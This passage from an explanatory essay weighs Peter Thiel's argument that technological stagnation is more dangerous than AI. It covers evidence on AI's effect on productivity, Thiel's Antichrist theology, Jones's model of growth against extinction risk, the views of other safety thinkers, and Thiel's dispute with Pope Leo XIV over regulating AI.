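This measure may somewhat overstate how novel papers that use AI are. A biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite computer science, and that alone can make the paper's combination of sources look unusual. Researchers also cite what is fashionable. But the two findings are compatible, because each paper can differ from earlier work in its field while thousands of them resemble each other.

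Ding and colleagues also mention a study of National Institutes of Health grant applications, which found that proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinctive. This is closer to what Thiel fears, since AI will help scientists write safe proposals if committees prefer them. It also supports his complaint about peer review.

AlphaFold had the opposite effect and led scientists towards proteins they had neglected, perhaps because it supplied information where there had been none, whereas most AI tools need plenty of it to start with. Hao's co-author James Evans and his team make a similar argument in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. They want AI that expands what scientists can observe and test, "not just cognition".

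### What AI has done to productivity so far

The clearest measurements come from offices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. In early 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI programming tools have improved enormously since then, so that result is out of date. When METR tried to repeat the test, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

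Effects on whole economies look smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that AI saved its users about 3 per cent of their time, with no detectable effect on pay or hours. In the United States, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimated that by August 2025 AI was saving 1.6 per cent of all working hours and might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, around half of what Thiel told Douthat the internet had added to growth. The productivity estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they saved and assumes they spent that time working.

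These estimates are more than a year old, and both the models and the number of people using them have changed a great deal. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a "productivity paradox", in which AI beats one benchmark after another while its economic impact grows more slowly. They think benchmarks mislead partly because their designers choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

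The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin only when an AI can do nearly everything a top scientist could do at a computer. The models of late 2026 can prove theorems that no human could, but they fall short of Epoch's standard for ordinary staff work, so they aren't yet the AI he had in mind. His forecast has therefore neither failed nor begun to come true.

Almost all of this evidence is about people who work at a screen, and there is no good measurement yet of how AI has affected the cost of building a power station or growing a tonne of wheat. The bottleneck formula applies to screen work too, because a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a month for the other side to sign it.

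### What would show that AI had ended the slowdown?

A single success, such as FDA approval of zasocitinib next year, wouldn't be enough, and neither would more spending on data centres.

The best economic evidence would be a decade in which American TFP grew about 1.9 per cent a year, as it did from 1920 to 1970, instead of the 1.0 per cent a year since 2019. Much of the increase would have to come from outside computing, because Thiel's thesis already accepts that computing is advancing. Industries outside the information sector added about 0.6 points a year between 2019 and 2024, so their contribution would need to at least double.

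It would take about ten years of data to be fairly confident that growth in total factor productivity had risen from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent. The swings since 2019 suggest that growth in a typical year is roughly 1.5 points above or below its average. If so, chance alone would move a ten-year average by about half a point, but it would move a two-year average by about 1 point, which is about as much as the rise itself.

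To credit AI with the rise, economists would also have to show that the rise was largest where people used AI most. Hill and Stein could do this for proteins because AlphaFold arrived suddenly and made more difference to some proteins than to others. This will be harder to show for whole industries, because the firms that adopt AI first tend to be well run already.

Signs in particular fields should come sooner. If AI is finding better drug targets as well as better molecules, about half of the first fifty or so AI-discovered drugs to go through phase 2 trials should pass, compared with a third of drugs in general. New drugs should routinely reach patients in five or six years instead of ten. The real price households pay for electricity should fall, as it did for decades before 1970. If reactors and power lines stay this expensive while AI keeps proving theorems, Thiel will have been right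 that a lack of intelligence wasn't what was holding them back.

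## Does the danger of stagnation justify accepting the risks of AI?

Thiel grants that AI could be dangerous, but he thinks a society without growth would be in greater danger. If he is right, slowing AI down to make it safer could backfire. His argument gives good reasons to want faster growth and to watch global regulators closely. It doesn't justify accepting a serious risk of human extinction, because slow growth rarely leads to tyranny and AI isn't the only way to speed growth up. He also expects only modest gains from AI, which further weakens the case for taking that risk.

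### Stagnation, fear and world government

Thiel argued in his 2011 essay that democratic compromise depends on growth. He has since gone further, predicting that a society that accepted limits to growth would become "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian". He adds that only AI offers much growth, so a country that stops AI is choosing stagnation.

In October 2024 Thiel told the Hoover Institution that there was some truth in warnings about nuclear war, engineered viruses and weapons guided by AI. He considered a totalitarian world government just as great a danger, because nobody could reverse it. He thinks people who warn about the other dangers are implicitly asking for such a government, since only a state with worldwide power could stop everyone from building a forbidden technology. He concludes that AI is dangerous but that it is "even more dangerous" to do without it.

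Thiel doesn't welcome catastrophe for the sake of growth. He told the Hoover Institution that he wanted a "narrow path" that avoids both disasters, but he gave no figure for how much risk would be too much.

### The religious version

Thiel, a Protestant, also makes this argument in religious terms, borrowing from René Girard, a literary scholar he knew at Stanford. Girard read the Bible's prophecies of the apocalypse as predictions that people, rather than God, would cause the destruction, using ever more powerful weapons. In Thiel's version, Armageddon is a man-made catastrophe, and the Antichrist is a person or system that falsely promises to prevent it. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him telling Ross Douthat that the Antichrist would take over by talking "nonstop"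 about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them in Rome in March 2026. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, which summarises leaked recordings, he thought Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lacked the charisma to be the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel sees climate activists and AI-safety researchers as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who help to build global institutions without knowing who will eventually run them.

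Thiel has also written two essays with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*. In the first, from late 2025, they ask whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist", a line quoted in IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*. One of their examples is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a brilliant businessman kills millions of people in a fake alien attack so that the frightened superpowers will make peace. The second, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, is mostly about Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict privately linked the Antichrist with Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped that a shared ethic among religions would bring world peace. They mention AI once in the essay, as something young people fear. Lichtenberg says this essay includes a detailed portrait of a regulating technocrat, but it doesn't, and Thiel described that figure in his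 talks and interviews instead.

Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, admits that the subject sounds "wacky" but asks readers to consider that the theory comes from Thiel, a friend with an exceptional record as an investor. That record is a reason to listen, but investing early in Facebook has little bearing on theology. Lichtenberg objects that the theory describes everyone who might regulate Thiel's companies, and that it ends debate because nobody can discuss a rule in good faith with people they consider the Antichrist's helpers. Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint from the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire*, that his description fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Thiel's financial interests don't make him wrong, but treating promises of safety as a warning sign makes it very hard to recognise a sensible safety rule.

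His use of St Paul is also doubtful. Most commentators read the verse as a warning about complacent people who say "peace and safety" just before disaster strikes. On that reading, the verse fits those who dismiss the dangers of AI at least as well as those who warn about them.

### Does slow growth lead to conflict?

The economist Benjamin Friedman gave the fullest defence of Thiel's starting point in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He found that Americans generally became more tolerant and more generous to the poor when living standards rose, and less so when they stalled. But the Great Depression, the worst slump, was an exception. It led to the New Deal in the United States, while in Germany it helped bring Hitler to power.

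Sudden losses of income seem to cause violence in poor countries. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, using rainfall to isolate the economy's effect on conflict from the reverse effect. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about half. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that far-right parties in rich countries increased their vote by about 30 per cent after financial crises, but they found no similar effect after ordinary recessions.

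These studies are about shocks, whereas Thiel's thesis is about decades of slow growth, so Japan is a better test. Its income per head has grown by less than 1 per cent a year since the early 1990s, and it is still a peaceful democracy with one of the lowest murder rates in the world. Fast growth doesn't guarantee peace or freedom either. Germany was growing quickly before 1914, and Thiel's interviewer at Hoover pointed out that people had expected China to become democratic as it got richer.

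Girard's theory also makes Thiel's premise harder to defend. Girard thought people fight because they copy each other's desires. If two rivals each want a throne because the other wants it, doubling everyone's income would not end their conflict, since there would still be only one throne.

Thiel has suggested that stagnation may have saved lives. He told the Hoover Institution that "maybe going very slow was better than racing towards Armageddon", and wondered whether people in a world as advanced as *The Jetsons* would already have destroyed themselves. If this is plausible, he can't assume that slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress.

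### How much would slowing AI cost?

Even someone who fears stagnation as much as Thiel does should start with the safest sources of growth. Other technologies are advancing too, so a government could license reactors faster and shorten drug trials before it accepted a large risk from AI. Neither reform could plausibly cause human extinction, and Thiel has wanted both for years.

Slowing AI also needn't mean stopping it. If AI would add one percentage point a year to growth, as Thiel thinks the internet did, a two-year delay would leave the economy about 2 per cent smaller than it would be without one. That is a lot of money, but losing it would be much less serious than a collapse into tyranny.

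If AI is only as important as the internet, slowing it can't doom civilisation, and controlling it shouldn't require a world government. If it is powerful enough to rescue a stagnant civilisation, it is probably powerful enough to do enormous harm. Thiel could reply that the benefits and dangers don't have to be the same size, but his own example would count against him. The danger he described to Hoover was drones that choose their own targets, which armies want because an enemy can jam the signal from a human operator. Such weapons could make war more likely without making anybody richer.

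### Would fear lead to a world government?

Thiel told Douthat that American agencies already regulate much of the world, because other countries defer to the FDA on drugs and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors. They do defer, but not always. Britain authorised the first mRNA Covid vaccine nine days before the FDA did, and China has built dozens of reactors under its own regulator.

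Earlier fears of catastrophe didn't produce a world state either. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads and later limited them by treaty. In 1987 independent governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Some proposals from people worried about extinction give Thiel better evidence. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if almost anyone could build a weapon that could destroy a city. He thought civilisation might survive only with near-total surveillance, and imagined everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He did not recommend building this system now. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an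 international ban on training powerful AI.

The less equipment AI needs, the more intrusive a limit on it would have to be. As long as the leading models require huge data centres full of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor the data centres and leave ordinary people alone. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If a dangerous model could one day run on a few home computers, enforcing a ban would start to look like what Thiel fears.

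Douthat objected that AI could itself serve a tyranny. He suggested that an Antichrist who had ended technological progress might still be very pleased with what Palantir had built so far. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing. This doesn't answer the objection, because a later government could use the software in ways its makers never intended. In another interview, Thiel had granted that face recognition might give China's rulers "more powerful Leninist controls". Past dictators needed thousands of informers to read letters and listen to calls, and AI could do much of that work. Building AI faster doesn't protect a democracy from tyranny at home, though it may protect it from a foreign one.

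### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked with Nicholas Bloom on falling research productivity, put numbers on the choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g*, but every year of using it brings a chance *δ* of extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. It should carry on as long as

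*g / δ > v*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average person consumes, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, *g/δ* is 10, which is above *v*, so society should use it. At a 2 per cent risk, *g/δ* falls to 5, which is below *v*, so society should never start using it.

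As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and need extra purchases less. The next table shows when society should stop if growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
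|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The acceptable risk therefore ranges from one in three to one in fifty, depending on an assumption that nobody can measure well. Longer lives make people more willing to gamble than higher incomes do, since extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, the way extra cars do. Jones found that if AI also halved death rates, people might rationally accept a one-time extinction risk of around one in four.

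Under this rule, Thiel's estimate of AI's benefits justifies little risk. AI that adds one percentage point to growth is worth using only if the risk of extinction is below about 0.17 per cent a year, a tenth of the limit for AI that brings growth of 10 per cent. If the boost lasted ten to fifteen years, as Thiel thinks the internet's did, the limit would total roughly 2 per cent over the whole period.

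The model treats a world without AI as perfectly safe, so it leaves out the danger Thiel cares about most. Subtracting the risk of stagnation from the risk of AI would account for that danger. If stagnation carried a 0.5 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, AI with a 1 per cent risk would add only half a percentage point. If stagnation were the riskier of the two, AI would be worth using even if it brought no growth.

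Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell developed a more careful version of this idea in "Existential Risk and Growth". A civilisation that already has nuclear weapons faces some danger every year. Richer people will spend more on safety, so faster growth could end the dangerous period sooner. This is a better defence of Thiel's conclusion than his own claim about zero-sum politics. It works if most of the danger comes from existing weapons, but much less well if the danger comes from inventing the next technology, as people who fear extinction from AI believe.

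Society can also pay to make AI safer. In a 2025 paper, Jones calculated that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations.

### A permanent loss and a delay

People who give weight to future generations have a further reason for caution, because humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If people could survive for another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, putting off a better future by ten years would lose one hundred-thousandth of that time. The delay would then be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 for a future in which people settle other galaxies, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years.

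Thiel could answer that a permanent world tyranny would also be a permanent loss. He is right that it might be harder to overthrow than past dictatorships, which had foreign enemies. But slowing AI would lead to such a tyranny only if stagnation followed, then a political breakdown, and then a regime that took over every country and never fell. If each step had a one-in-five chance of following the one before, the chance of all three would be under 1 per cent.

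Delay would also cause more immediate harm, since about 60 million people die every year. AI could save only some of them, and the drugs it helps design will still have to go through trials, but finding cures later would certainly mean more deaths. For the people who die in the meantime, the delay would be as permanent as extinction.

In a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom considered the question from the standpoint of people alive today. He compared AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old, people might live for 1,400 years on average. Someone who now expects 40 more years could then accept up to a 97 per cent chance of dying in the attempt and still raise her life expectancy. Under many of the assumptions he considered, Bostrom favoured developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly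 before deploying it fully.

That figure depends on AI nearly abolishing ageing. If AI added two years to her life instead, she should accept a risk of only about 5 per cent. The calculation also gives no weight to anyone born later. Many people would object to others taking such a gamble on their behalf, because nobody could opt out of it the way a patient can refuse an operation.

### Narrow tools and open-ended progress

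Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have most of AI's benefits without accepting the risks. In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", he argues that the danger lies in systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. A system with only one or two of these qualities is much easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than any person could, but it does nothing else and pursues no goals of its own. Aguirre would legally cap the computing power companies use to train and run AI, and make them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three qualities.

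If narrow tools can help find new drugs and materials, Thiel's choice between unlimited AI and stagnation is a false one. But AlphaFold has not yet led to a clear increase in drug development, and the laboratory experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo relied on a general-purpose model to choose what to test. Aguirre's plan might therefore give up some of AI's most useful work. It would also require governments to monitor chips and agree on international limits. Thiel would object, although tracking a few large data centres is much less intrusive than tracking people.

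Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes the fear of central control more seriously than many AI-safety writers do. In a 2025 essay on combining safety with a "dynamist vision", she borrows Virginia Postrel's distinction between people who trust open-ended experiment and people who want someone to manage the future. Toner worries that some safety proposals, such as restricting advanced AI to a few approved projects, take the second approach and could concentrate power dangerously. She prefers measures that help people notice and correct mistakes, such as openness at the leading companies, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

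Toner shares Thiel's distrust of a single authority, which is the best part of his argument, but she does not conclude that slowing AI is always worse. The weakness of her approach is that it relies on people learning from mistakes, and the first serious failure could be fatal. In that case, outside audits won't be enough unless somebody has the power to act on what the auditors find.

### The dispute with the Pope

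On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). In it, he asks governments to set binding limits on AI, above all on the battlefield, according to *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (Hale, 2026), a newsletter post that takes the Pope's side. Colsy (2026) explains in *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel’s techno-political empire?* that Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel with the prophet Nehemiah's patient rebuilding of Jerusalem, and that concentrated private power is one of Leo's main concerns.

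At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel argued that the encyclical would slow only one side in the race between the United States and China, and that Leo was therefore working for the Chinese Communists. The audience laughed at that line, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Thiel repeated the argument in an interview released on 24 September. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said, whereas some Americans might. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Leo was not a Communist agent but had acted as a "useful idiot". Hale notes that Thiel wondered aloud whether he had been too harsh. The Vatican did not respond to requests for comment.

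Others in technology disliked the encyclical for different reasons. In *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls it an "extremely political document" that argues for European-style regulation.

Several Catholic scholars replied to Thiel in the National Catholic Reporter. The church historian Massimo Faggioli saw a Cold War mentality in which anyone who isn't an ally must be working for the enemy. David Gibson of Fordham University thought Thiel resented anybody who set limits on what he wanted. These replies are mostly about Thiel's attitude and don't answer his point about China. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* answers it better by pointing out that Pope Leo warns against letting the state absorb individuals and families, a message unlikely to help the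 Chinese Communist Party.

Thiel is right that a moral appeal will carry more weight in countries where voters and churches can influence the government. If only those countries held back, they could fall behind. Bär's *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity* summarises Thiel's fear that democracies will restrict themselves while authoritarian states develop AI without restraint. But China does restrain its companies. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots, though largely to control their political content. Xi Jinping has also called for global governance of AI, and Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that Catholic observers disagree about whether he means it.

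An agreement that bound both the United States and China would answer Thiel's objection about China. But it would also look like the global regulation he associates with the Antichrist, so his two arguments together rule out almost any limit on AI. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere suggests that some limits could avoid both objections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each checked on the others with their own instruments, and none handed power to a world government. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air for years, but the treaty still ended most of the fallout.
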